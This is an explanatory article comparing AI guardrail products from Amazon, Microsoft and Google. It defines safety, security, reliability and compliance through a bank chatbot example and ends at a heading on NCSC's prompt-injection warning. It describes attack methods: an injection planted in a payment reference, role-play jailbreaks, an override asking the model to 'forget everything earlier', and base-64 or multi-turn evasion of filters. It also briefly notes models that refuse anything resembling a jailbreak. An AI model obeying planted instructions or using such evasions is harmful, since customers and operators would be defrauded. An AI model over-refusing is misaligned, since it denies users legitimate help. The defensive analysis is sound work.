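# Safety, security, reliability and compliance in AI guardrail products

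## What guardrail products do and what the four terms mean

A guardrail is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block, change or flag them. Companies use guardrails mainly with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because training alone does not always stop these models from producing abuse, obeying a stranger's instructions or confidently stating falsehoods. Most guardrail products combine four services: blocking harmful content (safety), stopping attackers (security), catching factual errors (reliability) and helping a company follow the rules that apply to it (compliance). These problems have different causes and victims, and a check that works well on one can be useless against another.

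### Where the checks sit and how they work

In its documentation, Microsoft describes a guardrail as a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk, where software scans for it, and what happens when it is detected. Software can scan the user's message before the model receives it and the model's answer before the user receives it. Agents are models that can act through tools such as a database, a web search or an email account. For agents only, software can also scan a request before the agent sends it to a tool, and the content the tool returns. When a control detects its risk, it labels the text and can also block it.

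*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveyed and tested guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce what its rules forbid. The stage at which a guardrail runs affects how much of the model's time a bad request uses. A check on the user's message can stop the request before the model starts work, while a check on the answer has to wait until the model has finished writing. Some experimental checks examine the model's internal state during generation, which typically requires access that a company renting a closed model over the internet does not have.

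Guardrail products usually check text in one of three ways. Pattern matching compares the text with fixed rules, such as a pattern for phone numbers or email addresses. It takes little computing power, and anyone can see why a rule fired, but it catches only what the rule's author foresaw. A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from examples to tell acceptable text from unacceptable. It handles new wordings better but typically needs a lot of training data. The third method uses a second language model to judge the text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. According to Wang and colleagues, this method captures meaning best but uses the most computing power.

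*DARWIN* (2026), a study of jailbreak attacks and guardrails, lists how several guard models produce a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 3 writes the word "safe" or "unsafe", which software then reads. With Google's ShieldGemma, software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next word, and a likelier "Yes" means unsafe. Using probabilities also lets a company change the threshold, for example to block at 30 per cent instead of 50.

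A guardrail can do more than allow or refuse an agent's tool calls. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which software intercepts each proposed call along with the agent's plan, then passes the call, blocks it, or returns it with corrective feedback so that the agent can try again. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. The guardrail checks whether each call is correct and necessary, so it catches mistakes as well as attacks.

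### One chatbot, four failures

Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that answers questions about the bank's products and can look up a customer's own account. The chatbot has a guardrail around it.

*Safety* here means preventing harm to people from what a model says or does. For example, a customer tells a chatbot that debt has made life not worth living, and the chatbot's reply encourages self-harm. This is a safety failure even though nobody attacked the system. A classifier trained on self-harm content has a fair chance of catching the reply.

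*Security* means protecting a system, its data and its users against someone who deliberately tries to subvert it. For example, a fraudster could send a bank customer one penny and use the payment's reference field to instruct the bank's AI model to add a link to its next answer. When the customer asks about recent payments, the model processes the reference, and the fraudster's link appears under the bank's name. A content classifier would miss the instruction because it contains no hate, violence or self-harm. A detector for planted instructions might catch it, provided the bank runs the detector on data from the account system as well as on what customers type.

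*Reliability* means doing the intended task correctly and consistently, which for a chatbot includes giving accurate answers. For example, a bank's chatbot might tell a customer that there is no fee for paying off a mortgage early, when the fee is 2 per cent. A groundedness check tests whether the source text supplied with an answer supports it. The check would probably flag this error if the bank had supplied its current price list. If the list dated from before the fee existed, the wrong answer would pass, because the check does not test whether the source itself is correct.

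*Compliance* means an organisation's ability to show that it meets the laws and rules that apply to it. Suppose a regulator requires the bank to keep records of what it tells borrowers, and asks to see the chatbot's records. If nobody switched on the logs, the bank has no records to show, even if every answer was correct. No text filter could have prevented this failure, because the bank lacked evidence. Compliance is also separate from following the bank's content policy, which is its own set of rules about what the chatbot may discuss. A chatbot that discusses a rival bank may break that policy without breaking any law.

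Real incidents spill over. The mistaken fee might also breach consumer law, and the planted link might cost somebody their savings.

### Dividing safety from security by intent

The distinction between safety and security is the most disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A secure system keeps information confidential, resists tampering and stays available under attack.

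Their example comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line that may garble it. She uses a public formula to compute a short number from the message, the checksum S = CRC(*m*), and sends it too. Bob applies the same formula to the message he received, *m′*, and compares CRC(*m′*) with S. If the two differ, noise has damaged the message or the checksum.

A checksum works well for detecting errors caused by noise, but it does not reveal changes made on purpose by an attacker, Eve. She can write her own *m′*, compute CRC(*m′*) and send both, and Bob's comparison will succeed. A longer checksum would not help, since Eve could compute it just as easily. Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), where *k* is a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Without *k*, Eve cannot produce a code that matches her altered text.

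Applied to guardrails, the example shows that a filter's good record on ordinary traffic is little evidence of how it will perform against someone who probes it for gaps. Lin and colleagues accordingly put jailbreaks and planted instructions under security. They put hallucination, a model's presentation of false information as fact, under safety, so the bank's wrong mortgage fee would be a safety failure in their scheme. Keeping reliability separate is useful in practice because it requires a different test. Checking a fee means comparing the answer with a price list, and a catalogue of harmful content would not help with that.

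The division by intent gives an awkward result when a user means to harm somebody else. Suppose a fraudster uses a role-play story to get past the model's refusals and has the bank's chatbot write a letter that will cheat a pensioner. The fraudster is an adversary, so by intent this is a security matter. Yet the harm falls on the pensioner, while no data leaves the bank, the service keeps running and no account changes. Lin and colleagues' definition covers the case only if the guardrail's proper working counts as part of the system's integrity.

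The case is harder to classify without the role-play, when the fraudster simply asks for the letter and the model writes it. The motive is just as bad, but it is a stretch to call a plain request an attack on the system. Lin and colleagues' summary of chatbot risks puts avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing deliberate misuse to generate malicious code under security, yet the same output could belong in either category, depending on who asked for it. A guardrail generally has access to the text but not the motive, and a novelist, a researcher and a fraudster can all type the same sentence.

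### Other ways to draw the line

In an earlier paper, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe safety as preventing harm that a system might inflict on the outside world, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. In the case of the role-play letter, the fraudster breaking the guardrail is a security failure, and the pensioner's loss is the resulting safety failure. Qi and colleagues used the same reasoning against critics who dismissed jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice they extracted was too naive to be dangerous. They argue that a guardrail an attacker can break is a security failure even when little harm follows, and that the harm is likely to grow as models become more powerful.

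They also explain why the two fields measure success differently. Safety work commonly tries to minimise the average loss over the inputs a system is likely to meet, roughly min E[L(θ, x)], where θ is the model's adjustable settings, x is an input and L is the damage done. Security work tries to minimise the worst loss an adversary can cause, min max L(θ, x), where the adversary chooses x. A fault that ordinary users hit once in a million conversations barely changes the average loss, but an attacker who has found out how to trigger it can do so every time. One working attack is therefore often enough to discredit a defence among security researchers, while a filter that a determined person can bypass may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm.

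Qi and colleagues want organisations to manage safety and security risks together without merging them. They cite medical devices as evidence that a safety regime can overlook attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk-management framework for device safety, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress passed legislation on device cybersecurity in 2022. Safety and security aims can also conflict. For example, training a model on adversarial inputs can make it more robust to attack but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

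*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines "safety" very broadly, as being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The pensioner's letter and the self-harm reply both fit this definition. The report's glossary defines security more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. Lin and colleagues had criticised the 2025 edition for using "safety" this broadly, arguing that it hides which remedy a risk calls for.

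Sources define AI safety differently. Qi and colleagues cite 2021 work by Hendrycks and others that treats many security problems as part of safety, and a 2023 essay by Thacker that treats safety as part of security. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, includes reliable behaviour in its definition of safety. *Trolley Problem, Safety Versus Security of Generative AI*, a column in the trade publication SecurityWeek, calls safety the "broadest category" and includes the accuracy of information in it. Standards bodies have their own definitions. A buyer who sees "AI safety" on a product page therefore cannot tell from the phrase whether the product checks facts, stops attackers or does neither.

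It may be better to classify each failure in more than one way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives every test two labels. The hazard is the harm that might result, such as violent crime or self-harm, and the attack is the technique used to bring it about, such as role-play or encoding. The fraudster's letter would then have non-violent crime as its hazard and role-play as its attack.

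The benchmark gives eight models whose weights anyone can download the same harmful requests twice, first plainly and then as jailbreaks. On average, 11.08 per cent of responses to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65 per cent of responses to the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks are related but separate properties. The results for individual models support this, since three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. One possible reason is that those models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The automated judges also tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so the percentages may be too high.

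### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The instruction in the penny payment is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is an *indirect* injection because it is in other material the model reads, not in the user's message.

Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. In the wording quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by an application's developer, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. Willison does not count an attack as prompt injection unless it combines trusted and untrusted text in this way.

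He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A poorly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Language models have a similar weakness. A developer writes "Summarise this email", the application appends the email, and the model receives a single piece of text in which nothing reliably separates the instruction from the email.

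The two attacks usually harm different people. A user who attempts a jailbreak wants the forbidden output, but the user in an indirect injection is often the victim, like the customer who only asked about recent payments.

Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues of AI attacks, the OWASP Top 10 for language models (2025) and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, accepts that there is some logic to this, since both attacks work through crafted input. It also points out that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" on their product pages without specifying which attacks they mean. This matters to the bank because a filter that scans only customers' messages will miss instructions in a payment reference, however well it recognises jailbreaks.

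### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a guardrail separates acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. The detection rate is the share of unacceptable cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags.

Suppose the bank's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent blocks 90 attacks and misses 10. It also blocks 198 of the 9,900 legitimate messages. Fewer than a third of the 288 messages it blocks are attacks, although both rates sound good. If the bank makes the guardrail stricter, detection might rise to 97 per cent and false positives to 6 per cent. The guardrail would then block seven more attacks a day, along with 396 more legitimate messages. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an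 attack does, which the rates don't measure.

A high detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a guardrail that blocks everything detects every attack. Wang and colleagues measured both missed attacks and false positives. A version of SelfDefend, one of the guardrails they tested, wrongly flagged 22.1 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that look toxic.

A detection rate also applies only to the set of attacks it was measured on. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, caught all 1,000 jailbreak prompts that Wang and colleagues had sampled from real use, but none of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Averaged over nine kinds of attack, it let through about 60 per cent, yet only 16 per cent of the attacks ended in a harmful answer, because the model behind it refused many of those it let through. If a vendor quotes the final success rate of attacks, that figure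 therefore depends partly on a model that someone else made.

Better engineering can bring both errors to zero for some policies, such as a ban on printing 16-digit numbers, which software can enforce exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for a ban on programs that would ever delete a file, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. The theorem shows that guards can't enforce every policy perfectly, but it doesn't give an error rate for any actual product.

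### Four questions for any failure

Since the labels conflict, it helps to put the same four questions to every case before naming it.

A failure may result from chance, a gap in training, an outdated document, a missing log or a person deliberately causing it. The cause determines whether the past frequency of such failures helps predict future risk.

*AI Safety vs AI Security in LLM Applications*, from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, distinguishes the two terms entirely by who or what is protected, with safety protecting people and security protecting systems and data. It adds that the same technique can serve either kind of attack. For example, a manipulative prompt can extract a recipe for napalm or somebody's passwords.

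A guardrail product's success can be measured by its average performance on ordinary traffic, a determined tester's failure to get past it, a comparison with a price list, or an auditor's approval. These are different kinds of evidence, and none can substitute for another.

Promptfoo assigns a company's safety work to machine-learning engineers, ethics committees and content teams, and its security work to security engineers and incident responders. The law may also treat safety and security failures differently. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model does, whereas a company that followed best practice might escape liability if users deliberately bypassed its guardrails. They call this area of law murky.

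For the bank, the answers might look like this:

| Failure | Cause | Who is protected | Measure of success | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply encourages self-harm | Gap in the model's training | The customer | Both error rates on realistic conversations | Content and model teams |
| Fraudster's link in an answer | A deliberate attacker | The customer and the bank's systems | Skilled testers fail to plant instructions | Security team |
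| Wrong mortgage fee | Model error or stale document | The customer relying on the answer | Share of answers that match current prices | Product team |
| No records for the regulator | Nobody switched on the logs | The public, through the regulator | An auditor can verify what the chatbot told borrowers | Compliance officers and management |

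## Amazon, Microsoft and Google: three ways to group the same checks

A bank that rents its chatbot's model from Amazon, Microsoft or Google can rent a guardrail from the same company. All three guardrails scan for hate speech, sexual content, jailbreaks and personal data, but the companies group these checks differently. Amazon lists attacks as a category of harmful content. Microsoft sells attack detection, a groundedness check and copyright matching as content safety, and Google includes hate-speech filters in a security product.

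### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, policy by policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out language models through a service called Bedrock. To build a guardrail, a customer turns on one or more kinds of check, which Amazon calls policies, and chooses the message users see when a check blocks something. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes six kinds.

The *content filter* has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attack. All except prompt attack concern the subject or tone of a text. In AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, hate includes dehumanising people because of their race or religion, insults include bullying, and misconduct covers crime and "harming, defrauding, or taking advantage of" somebody. A request for a letter to cheat a pensioner would count as misconduct, even if politely worded.

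The sixth category concerns what the user is trying to do to the model. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers jailbreaks, prompt injections and prompt leakage (attempts to extract the developer's instructions). In Amazon's example of an injection, a user of a banking application tells the model to forget everything earlier, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. A pizza recipe is harmless, so the message counts as an attack only because it contradicts the bank's instructions.

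To detect this, the filter has to distinguish the bank's words from the user's. "You are a banking assistant" and "You are a chemistry expert" have the same form, but the first is a legitimate instruction and the second may be an attack. Amazon therefore requires developers to put tags around the user's words when they call a model through either of two common interfaces. Without tags, the prompt-attack filter does not run on those calls, even if it is switched on. The other content filters, such as the one for insults, still check the user's messages.

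Each category has a strength setting of None, Low, Medium or High. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter rates its confidence that a text belongs to the category, and the strength determines how much confidence it needs before it blocks the text. Low blocks only high-confidence matches, Medium also blocks medium-confidence ones, and High blocks everything except text the filter rates as harmless. The setting doesn't take into account how bad the text is. At High, the hate filter blocks remarks that are only slightly likely to be hateful, and the prompt attack filter blocks text on a slight suspicion that a user wants to override the instructions, whether to get a recipe or somebody's account details.

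*Denied topics* are subjects the customer describes in a sentence or so, such as illegal investment advice. *Word filters* block exact words, such as profanity or a competitor's name. Both enforce the operator's content policy. But a ban on investment advice might also help a bank stay within its licence, so the same kind of check can serve either marketing or compliance.

*Sensitive-information filters* look for personal data, such as names and card numbers, and for patterns the customer defines. They can block the whole text or mask only the sensitive part.

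The remaining two policies deal with accuracy. *Contextual grounding checks* score how well the source material supports an answer and whether the answer addresses the question. *Automated Reasoning checks* compare the answer with rules that software has translated into formal logic. For grounding checks, the customer sets a minimum score between 0 and 0.99, and a higher minimum blocks more answers. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational answers. Automated Reasoning checks have no blocking setting and instead return findings for the customer's own software to act on.

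Combining these policies can weaken the bank's defence against the penny payment, in which a fraudster hides an instruction in a payment reference. Suppose the bank wants the grounding check to confirm that the chatbot reports payments correctly. The developer labels the customer's payment records as source text, which exempts them from every other policy, including prompt-attack detection, unless the developer adds a second label. Without that second label, the bank is better protected against wrong amounts, but the one check that might have caught the planted instruction no longer covers the payment reference. Even with both labels, the bank would be relying on a filter that Amazon describes as detecting attacks in users' prompts.

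### Attack detection as safety, hate speech as security

Microsoft's guardrails run in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and use classifiers from its Azure AI Content Safety service. *Azure AI Content Safety*, a 2024 product description from Microsoft, openly groups "risks, threats, and quality problems" together as things the service will detect. Microsoft now markets the service as Foundry Safety.

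Microsoft has four categories for harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It also offers Prompt Shields, which detect attacks, and checks for groundedness, personal data and protected material. Microsoft says the protected material check matches a model's output against known song lyrics, articles and recipes, and against public code on GitHub. Such copying mainly exposes the operator to a legal claim, although a match does not prove infringement, since the operator may have a licence. Another check, task adherence, detects when an agent's tool calls don't fit the user's request. Microsoft lists it in the same table of harm categories as violence and self-harm, although a mistaken tool call, such as opening the wrong file, may not harm anyone.

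Unlike Amazon's filter, Microsoft's Prompt Shields separate attacks by who carries them out. In Microsoft's documentation, the attacker in a user prompt attack is the user, and the attacker in a document attack is a third party who has hidden instructions in an email, file or web page. The document shield also scans what tools return to an agent, so a bank could use it on payment records. Both shields give a true-or-false result with no severity level. The terminology is still unsettled. The user shield used to be called "Jailbreak risk detection", and Microsoft now describes its target as "User Prompt injection attacks", the usage Willison objected to.

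A feature called spotlighting alters the document instead of evaluating it. It rewrites the text in base-64, a standard encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the model treats the contents as less trustworthy than the user's words. Spotlighting is off by default, and it sometimes causes the model to mention the encoding in its replies, which can confuse users.

Google treats Model Armor mainly as a security product. Customers can buy it alone or as part of Security Command Center, Google's security platform. It detects malicious links, personal data, prompt injection and jailbreaks, but Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* also lists filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A filter for child sexual abuse material is always on. Google defines prompt injection and jailbreaking separately, but one filter with one threshold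 covers both.

Google recommends different settings for the two kinds of risk within this product. For hate and harassment, it suggests starting with a threshold of High, which blocks only near-certain violations. For attacks, it suggests starting with Medium. The most sensitive setting may suit attacks, where a miss may be very damaging, but Google advises against it for general content because it would block too much harmless text. Google also recommends separate configurations for prompts, aimed at attacks, and for responses, aimed at leaks and harmful output.

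A customer who moved between these products and left every filter on "High" would get very different protection. High is the strictest setting in Amazon's content filter and the most lenient in Google's. It is also the most lenient in Microsoft's harm categories, where it flags only the most severe content. However, Microsoft's documentation labels High "most restrictive" and Low "least restrictive", the reverse of what its descriptions of the settings imply.

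Amazon's and Google's scales measure confidence, while Microsoft's measures severity. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-severity hate. A classifier could be almost certain that this is an insult, so a confidence threshold would probably block it even at the most lenient setting, while a severity threshold of Medium would let it pass. An ambiguous remark that might be a bomb threat would score low on confidence but high on severity.

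### The checks sorted by purpose

The following table groups the checks by the purpose they mainly serve, whatever heading the company sells them under.

| Check | Main purpose | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, insults, harassment | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual content | Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violence | Safety | Yes | Yes | Partly, under harassment and dangerous content |
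| Self-harm | Safety | No named category | Yes | No named category |
| Crime and fraud | Safety | Yes, as misconduct | No named category | Partly, as dangerous content |
| Jailbreaks | Security | Yes, as a content category | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions planted in documents | Security | Only if the developer submits the text for checking | Yes, as a separate check | Yes, with the jailbreak filter |
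| Attempts to extract the developer's instructions | Security | Yes, in the higher tier | No separate check | No separate check |
| Malicious links | Security | None in general release | None listed | Yes |
| Personal data | Security and compliance | Yes | In preview | Yes |
| Banned topics | Content policy | Yes | Yes, as custom categories | Yes, as custom topics |
| Banned words | Content policy | Yes | Yes, as a blocklist | None listed |
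| Groundedness | Reliability | Yes | In preview, not for agents | None listed |
| Answers against formal rules | Reliability and compliance | Yes, reports only | None listed | None listed |
| Agent's actions against the request | Reliability | None listed | In preview | None listed |
| Copyright matches | Compliance | None listed | Yes | None listed |

Only Microsoft has a category named self-harm, although encouraging a customer in debt to self-harm would be one of the clearest safety failures for a bank's chatbot. Amazon's violence filter covers the glorification of injury, and Google's dangerous-content filter covers the promotion of harmful activities, so either might catch such a reply. A buyer would have to test this rather than rely on the category names.

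There are few compliance entries because most of compliance lies outside the text these products check. Microsoft advertises more than 100 compliance certifications, and Google cites independent audits of its infrastructure. These certifications and audits cover the cloud companies' own systems. They don't show that the bank's chatbot gave borrowers the information the law requires, or that the bank kept a record of it.

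### The advertising and the stated limits

AWS's marketing page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, advertises "safety, privacy, and truthfulness safeguards" and says that Automated Reasoning delivers "provably truthful responses". AWS's technical documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, makes the narrower claim that the proof shows an answer is consistent with the rules the customer supplied, and covers only statements that those rules have variables for. In Amazon's example, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The check may find the claim valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine. The check also depends on language models to translate ordinary sentences into logic, works only in US English and does not protect against prompt injection.

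The same marketing page lists an accuracy of up to 99 per cent in identifying correct responses and a block rate of up to 88 per cent for harmful text and images. Both figures are maximums, and neither comes with a false-positive rate.

Microsoft promises "comprehensive safety controls" in its marketing and says that groundedness detection will "ensure outputs are reliable, accurate, and grounded in data". According to its documentation, groundedness detection is a preview feature that works for models but not for agents. An administrator can still add it to a guardrail assigned to an agent, but it has no effect there. The bank's chatbot is an agent because it looks up customers' accounts. If the bank built it in Foundry, the chatbot could quote the wrong mortgage fee even with the groundedness check turned on in its guardrail.

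Google Cloud's *Model Armor* calls the product "runtime security for generative and agentic AI". It includes "providing incorrect policy information" among the risks of customer-service chatbots and says Model Armor helps to mitigate these risks. None of the filters that Google lists compares an answer with a source, so the product seems unlikely to notice a wrong refund period or fee. This description, which buyers read first, is probably just loosely worded.

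In its documentation, Google is more careful about attacks. Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately, so an attacker can spread a request over several innocent-looking messages. It also doesn't decode text in base-64 or similar encodings. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reported that Amazon has begun to address the first weakness with a limited preview of checks that use earlier turns in the conversation.

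In AWS's *Prompt injection security*, Amazon accepts responsibility for the infrastructure that runs Bedrock but makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. A bank that buys attack detection is therefore still responsible if an attack succeeds. Amazon recommends a guardrail as one measure among several, including security testing and giving the application as few permissions as possible.

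### One configuration at the bank

Suppose the bank chooses Amazon's product. It sets the hate and insults filters to Medium, the prompt attack filter to High and the grounding threshold to 0.7. It also sets the guardrail to mask card numbers.

The problems these settings catch have different causes. Hateful messages come mostly from angry customers, and customers will probably be about as angry next month as they are now, so the bank can tune that filter on past traffic. Attackers adapt to a block, so last month's detection rate is a poor guide to next month's. Ungrounded answers come from the model, or from a price list that omits something the customer asked about.

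These differences suggest who should set each threshold. The content team knows what abuse the bank will tolerate in a complaint, the security team can hire testers to attack the chatbot, and the mortgage team knows whether the price list is complete. But the product's structure tends to give all the settings to security staff or administrators. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes how central security teams can impose guardrails on every account in an organisation. Trend Micro, a security company, has an audit rule requiring at least Medium strength for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. It lists a lower setting as a high-level risk under the heading "Security". A content team that chose Low for insults, so that customers could quote a rude employee, would fail that audit.

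The effect of a false alarm depends on which check raised it. If the insult filter blocks a message, the bank may never receive the customer's complaint. A customer who types "ignore what I said before, I meant the savings account" may set off the prompt-attack filter and have to rephrase. When a correct answer gets a low grounding score, the customer has to phone instead. This may happen fairly often in the product's basic tier, which gives lower scores to reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing.

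The worst false alarm might come from a strict self-harm filter. Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content include a message from a bereaved person who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. If a bank using Microsoft's product blocked user messages at the Low threshold to be cautious, it would refuse that person's request.

False alarms also add up, because any one check can block a message or answer. If six checks each wrongly flag 1 per cent of legitimate exchanges, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 per cent, of those exchanges. Each team could be satisfied with its own check's error rate while customers face the higher combined rate.

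The bank could not easily see this in its records. According to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, a content filter returns the category, the confidence, the strength setting and an action, which is either BLOCKED or NONE. The fields are the same for hate and prompt attack. A blocked prompt attack could come from a fraudster or from someone who wanted a pizza recipe, and these fields don't distinguish a jailbreak from an injection. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* shows that a failed grounding check also returns BLOCKED, with a score and a threshold. The bank can't tell from that result whether the answer was false or the price list was missing a line.

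A weekly total of blocked messages is therefore nearly meaningless. It combines stopped attackers, filtered abuse, caught errors and legitimate customers who were turned away, and it can rise because the guardrail has improved or got worse. To make the total useful, somebody has to read a sample from each category and decide which blocks were right.

Reading a sample requires logs, which create another conflict. If the bank switches on Bedrock's invocation logs, the text that the guardrail blocked appears in them as plain text. Engineers may then be able to read a message that the bank blocked to protect someone's personal data. Amazon suggests that customers who object disable the logs, but the bank would then lose part of the evidence a regulator may ask for. The usual answer is to keep the logs and restrict who can read them, which is a decision for compliance and security staff to make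 together.

### The practical case for one product

Despite these problems, companies have good reasons to buy the checks together. If every request passes through one enforcement point, no team can forget to connect the jailbreak detector to a new chatbot. Microsoft makes this argument for Foundry, where a company can define a guardrail once and apply it to models, agents and tool calls. Google's equivalent, floor settings, defines minimum requirements that every configuration in a project must meet. A bank with forty chatbots is probably better off with an adequate guardrail on all of them than an excellent one on thirty.

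Speed is another advantage. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service evaluates a user's message against all the chosen policies in parallel. Three checks that take 50, 80 and 200 milliseconds would therefore delay the message by about 200 milliseconds, compared with 330 if they ran one after another. A bank could also run separate products in parallel, but its engineers would have to build and maintain the connections.

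A combined product saves mostly staff time, because usage fees are low. Google charges 10 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process, after a free allowance of 2 million a month. A chatbot with 10,000 exchanges a day, at 500 tokens each, would use about 150 million tokens a month, which would cost the bank just under 15 dollars.

The best argument for a combined guardrail is that many attacks aim at harmful output. If a fraudster uses role-play to obtain a letter for cheating a pensioner, the attack filter may recognise the role-play in the request, and the misconduct filter may recognise the fraud in the answer. If each filter misses 40 per cent of such cases and their misses are unrelated, only 16 per cent get past both. A shared log also helps investigators. A request that looks a little like an attack and an answer that looks a little like fraud might each fall below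 its filter's threshold, but twenty such pairs from one customer would give the security team reason to call.

However, misses are often related. Model Armor doesn't decode base-64, so a fraudster who writes a request in base-64 and asks for the reply in base-64 may get past both the attack filter and the content filter. Prompt Shields treat requests for encoded output as a known type of attack. Two checks from one supplier are more likely to fail for the same reason than checks from two suppliers, but the only way to find out is to test them together.

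A single enforcement point can also spread a mistake. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. If a security team assigns its agent a guardrail designed to stop planted instructions and leaves out violence, the agent loses any violence filter the model had. Amazon updates the models behind its checks automatically and advises customers to keep testing. An update meant to catch new attacks could change how many legitimate messages the bank blocks, even if nobody at the bank changes a setting.

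The suppliers have started to unbundle their checks. Microsoft recommends using Foundry's guardrails with Defender for Cloud for security and Purview for data governance. In June 2026 Amazon released an interface that lets developers call individual checks at each step of an agent's work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that the steps carry different risks, which makes a "one-size-fits-all guardrail difficult to scale". The interface returns a score between 0 and 1, and the developer decides how to act on it. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* notes that the interface also treats prompt attack as a separate check from the content filters. Amazon now classifies the same attack in two ways, depending on which interface the customer uses.

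Amazon also lets other suppliers' guardrails run at its enforcement point. Its AgentCore service includes a gateway that controls which actions an agent may take. Since June 2026, Bedrock's guardrails have been able to check the calls that pass through this gateway, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The gateway's support for outside guardrails became generally available in December, and *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point has connected its own. A bank can now send all its agents' traffic through one gateway and still buy attack detection from a specialist. Its security team can then set the threshold for detecting attacks without changing the filter for insults.

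## The UK cyber agency's warning about prompt injection filters

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber security, recommends planning for prompt injection attacks that get past detection. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He also warned readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

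### Why the fix for databases doesn't work for language models

David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, the database attack it is named after. SQL injection has a dependable fix, and people who know that fix may expect a similar one for prompt injection.

Suppose a bank's website looks up branches by town. With a *parameterised query*, the developer sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, such as `SELECT address FROM branches WHERE town = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the fixed command before it fills the gap, so if a visitor types a command instead of a town, the database looks for a town with that name and finds none.

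A language model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and the payment references as one sequence of tokens, with no such gap between them. The model only predicts which token comes next, or as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers can make an attack less likely to work by scanning for planted instructions, training a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, or marking which parts of the input are data, as Microsoft's spotlighting does when it re-encodes a document. David C argues that all these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make. They don't rule out an attack, whereas a parameterised query makes it impossible for the visitor's text to run as a command.

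According to the post, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves. A decade of data leaks led to better defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches.

### A bank assistant as a confusable deputy

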